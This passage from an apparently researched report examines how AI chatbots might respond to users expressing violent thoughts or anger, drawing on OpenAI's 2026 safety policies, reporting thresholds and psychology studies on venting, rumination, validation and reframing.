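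The model's replies nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking. Such invitations were about one-sixth as likely at the seventh disclosure as at the first. The replies gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, 41% of the time. They named the risk about 85% of the time when the first disclosure was past self-injury, compared with about 27% when it was past suicidal thoughts.

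This model would have passed a test that checked only for sympathy and advice to seek help. That is a warning for anyone designing a chatbot for people with violent thoughts, because the chatbot could politely withdraw in the same way just as the fired man starts to say something important.

The study can't show how often that happens, because it covered one model, now well over a year old, and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the disclosures. Therapists played the clients, so nobody measured how the replies affected a person at risk. The researchers also counted any invitation to continue as good practice, which is reasonable for suicide but would be a mistake for violence. "Tell me more" could encourage the fired man to describe the scene again. A test for violent conversations would have to distinguish invitations to talk about the man's intentions and circumstances from invitations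 to elaborate on the fantasy.

### Ending the chat

OpenAI's published rules changed considerably during 2026. In April, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a system based on refusals and bans. The company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while allowing factual, historical and preventive discussion. Automated tools flag worrying accounts and conversations, and trained staff read them in context. If staff find a serious violation, they aim to revoke the user's access immediately, and the user can appeal.

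On October 30, OpenAI announced a step between an ordinary refusal and a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when the user seems to be "fixating" on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If this keeps happening, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The measure covers all users, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

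In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT will provide fewer details about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators, whatever the user's age or purpose. Users can still ask how such attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. If recent chats contain warning signs, the model will also be more cautious with other information that someone could misuse.

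OpenAI said the new safeguards would begin rolling out "in the next few weeks" but gave no date for any of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI's age prediction system was already running. In the announcement, the company didn't define warning signs or say how many chats or accounts it expected to stop.

Whom the rule affects depends on the definition of "fixating". A man who describes the same revenge scene for the twentieth night fits the term. A mother with OCD who keeps asking whether she is dangerous and a novelist who has spent a month writing about a murder also seem to fit it. If ChatGPT ends the mother's chat, she will probably take that as confirmation that she is dangerous.

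In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end chats with persistently abusive users, but instructed them not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This doesn't directly conflict with OpenAI's rule, which treats a preoccupation with violence as a reason to stop, since someone can be preoccupied without being about to act. But the two rules rest on different guesses about what people do when a chat ends.

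Ending the chat could help or harm a user with violent thoughts, and there isn't good evidence for either outcome. If they put the phone down and go to bed, they spend less time rehearsing those thoughts, and the chatbot's earlier agreement stops feeding into its next reply. But they might open another program with fewer safeguards, or decide that even a machine has given up on them. The company would then have reduced its own risk and left them worse off.

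OpenAI could find part of the answer by comparing people whose chats were ended with similar people whose chats continued. It could check whether they came back, returned to the same theme or later showed signs of planning violence. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Data on what users did next would be more informative than the number of chats ended.

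Until then, a designer who wants this option should use it only if the repetition continues after the chatbot has tried to change the subject. The last message should explain why the chat is ending, ask whether anyone is in immediate danger, give a way to reach a person and tell the man when he can come back.

### Trusted contacts, parents and crisis workers

Someone who knows the fired man can visit him or take him out for a meal, which a chatbot can't do. Friends and family were also the people who most often noticed warning signs before the attacks covered in the previous section.

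A *trusted contact* is someone a user names in advance, whom the company may alert if the user seems to need support. OpenAI has planned this feature since at least September 2025, when Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported on it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised the feature "soon" in February, and the April statement also said "soon".

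The user chooses the contact while calm, which makes an alert easier to accept than a call from a stranger. But the contact may be the person in danger, which is a bigger problem for violence than for suicide. If a man names his wife as his contact and then writes about hurting her, the alert should go to someone else. The company would have to check for this before sending anything, and would need a second contact or a trained reviewer as a backup.

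For teenagers, the contact is a parent. OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their accounts to their child's, and staff may notify the parents, without showing them the conversation, if the child seems to be in acute distress. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the child's account over violence. OpenAI is working on a similar alert for paused accounts. Such alerts don't always arrive. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the equivalent system for suicide had failed.

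Many chatbots offer the number of a crisis line. Moore and colleagues found that many of their participants went through repeated crises while using a chatbot, and infer that phone numbers may not work for everyone. They suggest having crisis responders read flagged conversations and join the chat themselves. This would spare users from making a call, but it would require many trained people, and OpenAI's human review already seems stretched. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it receives.

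### When to tell the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users. Without a breakdown, the figure could mean that the company sets a high threshold for referrals, misses most of the dangerous conversations, or both. According to Bot Mutiny, the company did not report the outcomes of these referrals or give a figure for an earlier quarter.

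The main alternative to letting companies decide for themselves is a public standard. *Between 988 and 911*, from NYU's Center on Tech Policy, proposes one. The title refers to the US phone numbers for crisis support and emergencies. The table compares that standard with OpenAI's April rules.

| | OpenAI | NYU Center on Tech Policy |
|---|---|---|
| When to tell the police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | A credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence |
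| Must the user have given details? | No, the user need not discuss target, means or timing | Yes, the threat must be specific |
| Who decides | Trained staff, with advice from mental health experts in difficult cases | Human reviewers |
| Less serious cases | A ban, closer review or no action | The provider's discretion, with 988 as a possible route when the person is in crisis |
| Public accountability | A report planned for early 2027 | A duty to publish an escalation policy and follow it |

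The most important difference is whether a threat must be specific. More than half of the mass shooters who told someone beforehand spoke of violence only in general terms, so a rule that requires specifics would miss many real warnings. A rule that doesn't would send police to many harmless people, because very few people who voice violent thoughts go on to attack. The NYU proposal partly addresses this by leaving vaguer cases to the provider, which could contact the person or a crisis service without involving the police.

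Banning a user doesn't by itself warn anyone, and the lack of a warning drew criticism after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. When a company closes an account because it fears the user is planning violence, its staff should at least have to record why they did or didn't refer the case.

### Whether reporting keeps people silent

If users learn that a company reads some conversations and calls the police, the people who most need to talk may stop confiding in the chatbot. The company would then lose its chance to help them or to notice a plan.

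Therapists have faced this problem since 1976, when California's Supreme Court ruled in the Tarasoff case that they have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Many US states later adopted similar duties. Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that did so at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet or avoided treatment, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. A comparison of states can't separate these explanations, and other changes in the same years could account for some of the increase. Still, the estimate is evidence that a reporting rule can increase the violence it is meant to prevent.

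A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Among future attackers who would confide in a chatbot, let *c* be the share whom a good conversation alone would stop, *r* the further share whom a referral would stop, and *d* the share who would stay silent because they feared a referral. Reporting prevents more attacks than it costs if

(c + r)(1 − d) > c, which is the same as d < r / (c + r).

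Suppose that conversation stops 10% of these people. If referrals would stop another 30%, reporting is worthwhile unless it keeps more than 75% of them from talking. If referrals would stop only another 2%, because staff miss most cases or the police can do little, keeping 17% from talking would cancel the benefit. Nobody knows these three percentages for chatbots. The formula also leaves out harmless people. Some of them would get a needless visit from the police, and many more would lose a place to talk.

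Companies can reduce *d* without giving up referrals by telling users exactly what triggers one. A mother with intrusive thoughts could read that a thought she doesn't want to act on won't lead to a report. A careful attacker could also learn from a published threshold what to leave out, but many attackers who reveal their plans seem to want help and are less likely to study the rules.

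## Responding to anger: catharsis, rumination and calming down

Suppose the fired man tells the chatbot that he isn't going to do anything but is still furious. The chatbot could encourage him to let the anger out, distract him, or help him calm down. Popular advice has long favored letting it out. Psychologists call this *venting*, which means expressing anger in words or acts without trying to change how one sees its cause. They have tested it since the 1950s, and most of the results are evidence against it.

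### The pressure model and its first tests

The advice to vent treats anger as pressure in a closed container. According to this view, frustration adds to the pressure, and a person who never lets any out will eventually explode. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame* (2002), the psychologist Brad Bushman traces the idea to Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, who proposed in the 1890s that patients with hysteria needed to discharge the emotion attached to a past injury. They thought direct aggression could discharge the emotion left by an insult, and they gave revenge as an example of a reaction with a "cathartic" effect.

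R. H. Hornberger published one of the first experiments on catharsis in 1959. An accomplice of the researcher insulted each participant. Half of the participants then hammered nails for ten minutes, after which everyone had a chance to criticize the accomplice. Those who had hammered were more hostile than those who had not, the opposite of what we would expect if hammering released anger.

By 1973 the psychologist Albert Bandura was calling for a moratorium on catharsis theory and on venting in therapy. In 1977, Russell Geen and Michael Quanty reviewed the research and concluded that venting doesn't reduce aggression and, if anything, increases it.

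They did find one exception. Venting can lower bodily arousal, such as a racing heart, if the person directs it at whoever provoked them and believes that this person won't retaliate. Venting at a substitute doesn't have this effect, and a chatbot is a substitute, so the exception gives no reason to expect that cursing the boss to a chatbot will calm the man physically. Even if it did, that wouldn't prove he had become less aggressive. If he felt relief after hurting his boss, he might be more willing to hurt someone again.

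### Six hundred insulted students

Bushman's experiment tested a form of venting that some self-help books recommended, in which the angry person pictures their enemy's face on a punching bag.

1. Each of 600 students, half of them women, wrote a paragraph on abortion. It came back with very low marks, supposedly from another participant, and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" The critic did not exist.
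2. Bushman randomly assigned 200 students to each of three groups. One group hit a punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about the critic, with a photograph of the supposed critic on a screen. Another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, with a photograph of someone exercising. The third sat quietly for two minutes.
3. The students rated how well 15 words such as "furious" described their feelings, which gave an anger score from 15 to 75.
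4. They played a reaction-time game against the critic. Before each of 25 rounds, they chose how loud a blast of noise the critic would hear on losing, and the winner also controlled how long it lasted. They could choose no noise at all. Bushman combined loudness and length into one aggression score, with zero as the average.

Half of the students played the game before they rated their anger, and the order made no difference.

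| Average score | Sat quietly | Hit the bag, thinking of fitness | Hit the bag, thinking of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 26.25 | 27.32 | 29.78 |
| Aggression | −0.21 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Positive mood | 29.61 | 29.71 | 30.11 |

The students in the last column, who hit the bag while thinking of their critic, were the angriest and most aggressive group, although the catharsis hypothesis predicts they would be the least. One man in the group became so angry that he punched a hole in the laboratory wall. On average, the group was 0.31 standard deviations angrier and 0.30 standard deviations more aggressive than the students who sat quietly. These are small effects. If you picked one student at random from each of these two groups, the one who had hit the bag would be the more aggressive about 58% of the time.

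The students who thought about fitness hit the bag more often than those who thought about the critic (about 128 times, against 112) but were less angry, so exertion can't explain the difference. Their thoughts seem to have mattered more than the punching.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of hitting itself. Bushman writes that hitting a bag can increase aggression even in people who are thinking about something else, but the fitness group's aggression score did not differ reliably from either of the other groups' scores. The experiment also had no group that sat still while thinking about the critic, which would be closer to typing violent thoughts to an AI.

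### Why going over it keeps anger alive

Bushman explains the result with Leonard Berkowitz's theory that memory is a network, in which aggressive thoughts are linked to one another and to angry feelings, bodily reactions and urges to act. The bad feeling caused by an insult activates some of these links. The activation then spreads, so one aggressive thought makes the next come more easily. When the fired man pictures his boss, he also revives the anger, the tension and the thoughts of what he would like to do. If the theory is right, venting should strengthen anger, especially if the person thinks about its source, and anger should fade once attention moves elsewhere. Bushman's results fit this prediction, although he measured moods and noise blasts, not the thoughts that are supposed to connect them.

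Other experiments did not use a punching bag. In 1998, Cheryl Rusting and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema made students angry with a story about an unfair professor, asking them to imagine themselves in a similar situation. Some students then wrote about their emotions and themselves, while others wrote about neutral topics such as the layout of the local post office. After 20 minutes, the first group was angrier. In a 1974 study by Vladimir Konečni, people who worked on math problems after being insulted were less aggressive towards the person who had insulted them.

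Anger generally fades within about ten minutes if people don't ruminate, according to research cited in *Chewing on It Can Chew You Up* (2005), by Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues. They ran three experiments to test whether people who ruminate take their anger out on someone else. In each, the researchers provoked students, led some of them to ruminate, and then gave them a chance to harm a person who had nothing to do with the provocation. For some students, this person first did something mildly annoying.

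| Students analyzed | How some of them ruminated | The third person's small offense | The chance to do harm | Effect of rumination after the offense, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Wrote about themselves for 25 minutes | Read quiz questions badly | A poor rating for a paid job | 0.92 |
| 347 | Wrote for 20 minutes about the study and the people in it | Gave slightly critical marks | Hot sauce for someone who hates spicy food | 0.68 |
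| 85 | Took a harsh review of their essay away for eight hours | Gave slightly critical marks | Noise blasts | 0.48 |

Rumination made no reliable difference when the third person had done nothing annoying or, in the second experiment, when the students had not been provoked earlier. The danger therefore seems to be that people who ruminate overreact to minor annoyances. The students who had ruminated took the slightly critical marks as harsher, and this accounted statistically for the extra hot sauce. In the third experiment, the effect appeared only in the first round of the noise game. After that, everyone matched the noise their opponent seemed to be choosing.

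If the fired man spends an evening going over his dismissal, he may therefore be most dangerous to whoever irritates him next. That fits the finding that patients at risk of psychosis attacked different people from those they had imagined attacking. There is some evidence of the same pattern outside the laboratory. The University of Kent (2012) reported that boys affiliated with street gangs in three London schools were most inclined to take their anger out on innocent people if they ruminated on it. That is a correlation, and boys with more to be angry about may also ruminate more.

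The writing prompts in the first of the three experiments never mentioned the provocation. They included "what kind of a person you are" and "why people treat you the way they do". Students who received them did not report thinking about the provocation more than the others did, but they felt worse while writing and rated the annoying assistant more harshly. The experiment was very small, with 42 people in six conditions, but the prompts matter to chatbot designers because a well-meaning chatbot could easily ask an angry person the same things.

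Pedersen, Denson and colleagues also found that rumination can increase aggression even when people don't dwell on the provocation. Dwelling on the provocation increased anger, thoughts of aggressive action and cardiovascular arousal, while dwelling on oneself increased anger and self-criticism. It is less clear whether thinking about one event in detail is better than asking in general why such things happen. *Effects of abstract versus concrete rumination about anger on affect* notes that little research has examined this difference in anger, as opposed to depression.

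### What calming down does

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, by Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), is the largest review of the alternatives. It pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants and separated activities that calm the body, such as slow breathing, muscle relaxation, meditation and yoga, from activities that rouse it, such as running, cycling and hitting things. Effects are reported as *g*, the difference, measured in standard deviations, between people who did the activity and people who did not, or between the same people before and after. A negative *g* means less anger, hostility or aggression.

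| | *g* | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Arousing activities, all studies | −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.09 |
| Calming activities, all studies | −0.63 | −0.82 to −0.43 |
| with people whom researchers had provoked | −0.22 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| with criminal offenders | −0.65 | −1.11 to −0.19 |
| delivered by a digital device | −0.40 | −0.50 to −0.30 |
| measured by participants' own reports | −0.68 | −0.89 to −0.46 |
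| measured by other people's reports | −0.10 | −0.44 to 0.24 |

On average, calming activities helped and arousing ones had no effect. Punching or kicking an object had a *g* of −0.13, which was not statistically significant and came from only seven results. The review therefore suggests that hitting things doesn't help, but it doesn't confirm that it makes people angrier. Bushman's experiment suggests that hitting things becomes harmful when the person is also thinking about an enemy. The individual activities that the review analyzes separately were all forms of exercise or physical exertion, so it provides little evidence about venting in words.

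The result for provoked people is the most relevant to the fired man, but it is among the weakest. Kjærvik and Bushman write that calming activities worked even when participants were provoked, but their estimate for this group is about a third of the overall effect, and its range just includes zero. Most of the evidence comes from participants who had not been provoked. They often attended a course, averaging about 14 sessions, and were less angry by the end. The evidence is therefore much stronger for learning to relax as a habit than for doing a single breathing exercise in the middle of a rage.

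Participants also reported more improvement in their anger than other people noticed. People who have spent weeks learning to control their anger have reason to say it has improved. Parents, teachers, partners and peers saw almost no change, although this estimate rests on only 23 results.

The other figures are more encouraging for chatbot designers. Calming activities worked when a digital device delivered them, and they seemed to work about as well for offenders as for other people. They also worked better when they included some work on thoughts (−0.73) than when they addressed the body alone (−0.34). This is a reason to combine them with *reappraisal*, which means changing an emotion by coming to see its cause differently. The fired man might come to see that his boss was carrying out someone else's decision, if that is true, and he will find this easier to consider once he has calmed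 down.

### Why one review finds that exercise helps

A newer review appears to contradict the finding on arousing activities. *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior* (Zhang and Lee, 2026) pooled 25 studies of 2,772 children and adolescents. Exercise reduced their anger by 0.64 standard deviations, nearly the same effect that Kjærvik and Bushman found for calming activities. It also reduced physical aggression by 0.70 standard deviations but had no clear effect on verbal aggression.

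Differences in what people did and for how long explain most of the conflict. Zhang and Lee excluded single sessions and included programs lasting 8 to 52 weeks. Their results show whether a teenager who has played soccer twice a week for months is less angry in general, but not whether a run calms someone who is angry now. Kjærvik and Bushman's figures fit this explanation, since arousing activities tended to do better with more sessions, in groups, and outside the laboratory.

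The effect on anger also depends on the kind of exercise. In Kjærvik and Bushman's review, ball sports, physical education classes and aerobic exercise all reduced anger by about 0.3 standard deviations, while jogging increased it by 0.71. Averaged together, these effects come close to zero. Zhang and Lee's studies were mainly of team sports, martial arts and aerobic exercise. They also counted yoga as exercise, whereas Kjærvik and Bushman counted it as calming, but this explains little of the difference between the reviews' results, because only one of Zhang and Lee's twelve studies of anger used yoga.

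Zhang and Lee's estimate is also uncertain. They rated every comparison in their network of exercise types as low or very low in certainty. The studies disagreed widely, and participants nearly always knew they were in the exercise group. A chatbot could still reasonably suggest a regular team sport for an angry teenager to try over the coming months, but it shouldn't tell the fired man to go for a run tonight to release his anger.

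### Why feeling better is poor evidence

Many people are sure that venting works, even if it doesn't. To find out why, Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, looked at people who regularly play video games. In two studies, players rated their mood and aggressive feelings before and after each gaming session for two weeks, then said how strongly they believed that violent games reduce aggression.

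| Average rating | Before playing | After playing |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, first study (1 to 9) | 6.42 | 6.58 |
| Mood, second study (1 to 9) | 6.30 | 6.58 |
| Aggressive feelings, first study (1 to 5) | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Aggressive feelings, second study (1 to 5) | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Players were in a slightly better mood after playing but felt slightly more aggressive. Those who were in a better mood after a violent game believed more strongly in catharsis. In the second study, that belief had no clear relation to how aggressive they felt afterwards. Kersten and Greitemeyer conclude that players mistake a better mood for a loss of aggression.

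The study can't prove this, because people who already believe in catharsis might enjoy violent games more. It also doesn't show that violence in the games caused the aggressive feelings, which rose after nonviolent games too, and rose more when the game was competitive or the player did badly. But it does show that mood can improve while aggression rises, so a better mood isn't good evidence that venting or talking to a chatbot has reduced aggression.

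Rumination can seem to help when it doesn't. According to the University of Kent, going over a grievance lets people plan revenge and justify their anger, which can make them feel better while keeping their wish for revenge alive. People can also mistake the effect of time for the effect of the chatbot. If anger usually fades within ten minutes, a man who types for twenty will often feel better whatever the chatbot writes, and he will probably credit the chatbot.

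A designer therefore can't treat "thanks, I needed that" or a high rating as a sign that a conversation made anyone safer. It would be more useful to ask the man what he now wants to do about his boss, and to compare his answer with those of similar people who got a different kind of reply.

### From noise blasts to serious violence

None of these experiments involved a chatbot or serious violence, and some of their findings transfer better than others.

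The provocations were mild and came from strangers. Unlike a student who reads a rude comment on an essay, the fired man has lost his income and standing, and he may dwell on the loss for months. The experiments followed people for minutes or hours, so they can't show what happens to a grievance like his. Rumination could be more harmful after a serious loss than it was in the laboratory. Distraction could also be useless, because the man will still be unemployed afterward.

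The measures of aggression are a bigger problem. The researchers invited students to blast someone with noise or give them a cup of hot sauce, with no risk of punishment. Attacking a person in real life means overcoming fear, conscience and the prospect of prison, and it may take planning. Something that makes a student choose a slightly louder noise won't necessarily make anyone commit an assault, so nobody can convert an effect of 0.30 standard deviations on noise blasts into a number of extra attacks.

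People also choose to confide in a chatbot. Bushman asked students to hit a punching bag, though only 6% of the men and 1% of the women had picked that activity as their first choice. Venting might work better for people who want to do it, but the players in Kersten and Greitemeyer's study chose their own games and felt no less aggressive afterwards.

The writing experiments come closest to an angry user's chat with an AI. Participants spent twenty minutes writing about a bad experience and the people involved, but nobody replied. A reply could interrupt the rumination or extend it, and one that takes the user's side might have effects that experiments on people writing alone couldn't detect.

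This evidence is strong enough to reject the pressure model as a reason to encourage venting, but much too weak to show that venting to a chatbot causes serious violence. It is also no reason to stop the man from telling the chatbot what happened, since describing an event once is different from returning to it all evening.

### What a reply should do first

When a man is furious as he writes, the chatbot should ask whether he means to act, then try to gain time. Anger usually falls within minutes if nothing renews it, and until then he is more likely to act on impulse or misread a small slight. The chatbot might write, "Anyone would find that hard, and you don't have to decide anything about him tonight. Is there somewhere quiet you can sit for ten minutes? Try breathing out more slowly than you breathe in. I'll be here afterwards if you want to work out what to do about money." This reply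 briefly acknowledges his anger, puts off any decision, gives him something physical to do and moves the conversation towards a problem he can solve.

The breathing exercise is the least certain part, because the result for provoked people was weak. If he dislikes it, the chatbot shouldn't insist. Anything absorbing that doesn't involve the boss, such as cooking or a puzzle, could distract him instead. But distraction only helps him get through the first half hour. When he is calmer, the chatbot can help him look at the event differently or plan his next step, and he will need that help if the anger returns every night.

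A reply that feeds rumination can sound warmer than this one. It might read, "After everything you gave that place, he threw you out, and he probably slept fine that night. What would you say if he were standing in front of you? Why do you think people keep treating you this way?" A filter for threats would pass this reply because it doesn't mention violence. But the opening replays the humiliation and adds an insult the man hadn't thought of, that the boss slept well. He would probably answer both questions at length. The first invites him to rehearse a confrontation. The second is almost the same as the prompt that made students harsher towards a stranger, and it turns one dismissal into a pattern of mistreatment.

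## Acknowledging feelings without endorsing the plan: what listeners do to anger

Unlike the students in the rumination experiments, who wrote alone, the fired man gets a reply to every message, so a designer has to decide what a good listener would write back. Most experiments on this question compare sympathy with *reframing*, the psychologists' term for offering another way of seeing what happened. Reframing is an attempt to prompt reappraisal in someone else, who may reject it.

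### Sympathetic friends and reframing friends

In *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012), 89 psychology students each brought a close friend, partner or sibling to the laboratory.

1. The guest watched a film of about ten minutes on child prostitution, cruelty to animals and the Nazi concentration camps.
2. Meanwhile, the student read instructions for one of four ways of listening, which the researchers had assigned at random.
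3. The two talked about the film for five to ten minutes.
4. The guest rated how upset they felt. Two days later, 81 of the guests watched the film again and repeated the ratings.

| How the friend listened | Upset after talking (1 to 10) | Upset two days later (1 to 10) | Closeness to the friend after talking (1 to 7) | How much the talk had helped (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sympathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
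| With reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| With both | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| With neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Guests whose friends reframed the film were less upset after the conversation. The gap was wider at the second viewing, at about 0.6 standard deviations. Sympathy made guests more upset at first, but it also made them feel closer to the friend and less lonely. All of these effects of sympathy had faded two days later. Guests who had received sympathy still tended to rate the talk as more helpful, although this difference was not statistically significant.

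The reframing friends' script had them insist that the guest's feelings were normal and legitimate, then point out changes the footage had helped bring about, such as stricter laws and the closure of the animal markets. They did not contradict the guest, and even the friends who had to stay emotionally neutral used this script. The experiment therefore supports acknowledging a feeling before reframing, but it provides no evidence for reframing without acknowledgment.

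It also concerned distress at the suffering of strangers. The guests had no grudge against anyone they knew. Their friends could offer encouraging facts, but a chatbot has only what the man has written about the boss.

Other experiments with different listeners had similar results. In 2004, Stephen Lepore and colleagues had female students watch a disturbing film and then talk to a supportive person, talk to someone who questioned their view of it, talk alone, or not talk. According to Nils and Rimé, only the students whose listener questioned their view recovered better than those who did not talk.

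*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* used support messages, which are closer to what a chatbot produces. Among people who had written about their emotions, those who received a message that reappraised the event reported fewer emotional symptoms than those who received a sympathetic one (average scores of 1.30 and 1.86). People who received no reply scored 1.69, not reliably different from the sympathetic group's score. The messages made no difference to participants whose writing task had already led them to reappraise the event, so someone who is already working out another view may not need the chatbot to supply one.

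In online conversations, a listener's questions can affect how a person feels about a bad experience. *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2020) compared chats that prompted people to recount the emotional details of a bad experience with chats that prompted them to look at it from a broader perspective. People given the broader prompts felt less bad afterward and had a greater sense of closure. They also used "you" more often to mean anyone, as in "you can't always get what you want". A chatbot designer can similarly choose between asking "What did he say next?" and "How does this look when you think about the whole year?"

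### Complaining about an unfair boss

Michael Baer and colleagues studied a situation much nearer to the fired man's. They surveyed 170 London bus drivers and 25 supervisors, according to ASU News' *Venting about an unfair boss could be trouble all around, study finds*. Drivers who talked more with coworkers about a supervisor's unfairness were angrier, less hopeful and less forgiving. A survey can't fully separate cause from effect, since the angriest drivers may have had the most to talk about.

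The University of Georgia's *Why venting at work just makes you angrier* describes a follow-up laboratory study with 105 students, who each brought a friend. An experimenter rudely cut the student's task short and marked correct answers as wrong. The friend, whom the researchers had briefed separately, either listened and said little or reframed the event with remarks such as "Maybe she was having a bad day." Students whose friends reframed the event had fewer negative feelings towards the experimenters and were much more likely to help tidy the room afterwards.

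Tidying a room is behavior, which few studies of listeners measure, but it resembles violence even less than a blast of noise does.

The sample remark would also be a poor choice for the fired man. "Maybe your boss was having a bad day" sounds like an excuse when the bad day cost him his income, and the chatbot has no evidence that it is true. ASU News notes that reframing in this research includes concern and suggestions for coping, and differs from telling someone to get over it. A chatbot could ask what the man can still change. If the dismissal was unlawful, for instance, he may have a legal claim, and talking him out of his sense of injustice would do him a disservice.

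Workers complain or hear complaints about four times a day on average, according to *The Right Way to Vent Without Increasing Your Stress Levels* (Stratton, 2019). Management researcher Kristin Behfar and her colleagues ran three studies of the listener's role, beginning with a survey of nurses, and concluded that some listeners help people solve the problem they are complaining about (CMA, *How Good Listening Can Impact Venting in the Workplace*). *How to Curb Complaining* (Psychology Today, 2022) calls the recommended role a "challenger listener", who first hears the person out and then complicates their thinking, perhaps by raising the other side's perspective or a blind spot.

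### What acknowledgment does by itself

To clinicians, *validation* means telling someone that their response makes sense in their situation, which is close to what acknowledgment means here. Therapists rely on it heavily, but the experimental evidence is more limited than you might expect from its popularity.

In 2011, Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti gave students a stressful math task and either validating or invalidating feedback. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the invalidated students became more distressed, and their heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose. The validated students' heart rate fell and their skin conductance rose less steeply, but their distress did not change significantly.

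With only those two groups, nobody could tell whether validation had helped or invalidation had hurt. Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues added a control group in *The Power of Invalidating Communication*. Ninety volunteers attempted three arithmetic tasks that were impossible to finish in time. After each task, the control group typed their feelings into an online form and got no reply. The others told an experimenter how they felt, and the experimenter either normalized the feeling ("lots of people have said that they felt that way") or dismissed it ("you shouldn't be as stressed/frustrated as this").

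The validated volunteers did no better than those who had typed into the form. The invalidated volunteers were more aroused on several measures, and they smiled at the experimenter and turned towards them less than the validated volunteers did. Acknowledgment may therefore work mainly by avoiding the harm of a dismissive reply. Avoiding that harm is still a good reason to include it, but these results are also a reason not to expect acknowledgment alone to calm anyone.

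Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) describes three experiments in which 307 students recalled something that had made them intensely angry and then told a researcher about it. Some heard replies such as "Of course you'd be angry about that", and others heard "Why would that make you so angry?" Validation restored the students' positive emotions, but the two groups did not differ in negative emotions.

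Angry people might also respond worse to validation than people who are sad or ashamed. Kuo and colleagues point out that angry people already tend to feel certain, and that anger moves people towards its target, so validating it could strengthen both tendencies. They tested this with 126 students, who listened to a story about being rejected and then read that 90% of others had felt the same. Validation didn't appear to increase distress in the angry students, but only eight people in that condition had anger or disgust as their strongest emotion. Until someone tests this plausible worry properly, a designer can keep the acknowledgment short and limit it to the feeling ("you're furious"), since "of course you are, after what he did" also implies that the boss did something wrong.

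### Why the less helpful reply can feel better

In *co-rumination*, two people go over a problem again and again, supporting each other while they dwell on the details and the bad feelings. The psychologist Amanda Rose described it in 2002 in children and teenagers. Those who co-ruminated more tended to have closer friendships, but also more depression and anxiety.

Nils and Rimé offer an explanation of how both can happen:

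1. Telling the story brings back the original emotion, because the person still sees the event as they did when it happened.
2. The friend's sympathy comforts them and brings the two closer.
3. The person takes this relief for recovery.
4. Within hours the relief fades, the emotion returns, and so does the need to talk.

Their results fit the second and third steps. Guests whose friends sympathized felt closer to them and tended to think the conversation had helped, although it had not made them less upset. The experiment included only one conversation, so it could not show whether the cycle repeats. There was also no sign that a single sympathetic talk does lasting damage, since two days later those guests were about as upset as guests whose friends had offered neither sympathy nor reframing.

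Friends usually take turns talking about their troubles, so each gets interrupted by the other's. A chatbot has no troubles to bring up, so every turn can return to the boss. The fired man would probably like that. If he compared a warm reply that stayed on his grievance with one that helped him see the situation more broadly, he might well choose the first, because he would feel its benefit immediately and the second's only days later.

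Listeners can also combine sympathy with reframing. Guests whose friends did both rated the talk highest on average. The differences between the groups are too small to rely on, but they don't support the idea that people will only accept agreement.

### Trials of venting to a chatbot

In *AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025), 150 students in Singapore vented about frustrating experiences with other people in two sessions, one week apart. In one session, they spent ten minutes describing an experience to My AI, a chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat. In the other, they wrote about one in a Word document. Half of the students used the chatbot first.

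Students reported less anger, frustration and fear after using the chatbot than after using the document. Sadness and stress did not differ reliably, according to *When No One's Around to Listen*, an account from Singapore Management University, where Hu did the research. The students did not feel less lonely or better supported either.

This is evidence that a responsive chatbot can leave people less angry than writing alone. But writing alone is a weak comparison, since it kept students angry in the rumination experiments. A group that spent ten minutes on a puzzle might have ended up calmer than either group. The trial also doesn't show what helped. My AI may have acknowledged the students' feelings, reframed the event or simply distracted them by asking questions.

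The surveys came right after each session. *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) quotes Hu as saying that the long-term benefits "remain unexplored". This is a serious gap because, in the experiments with human listeners, the effects of sympathy and reframing differed most after two days.

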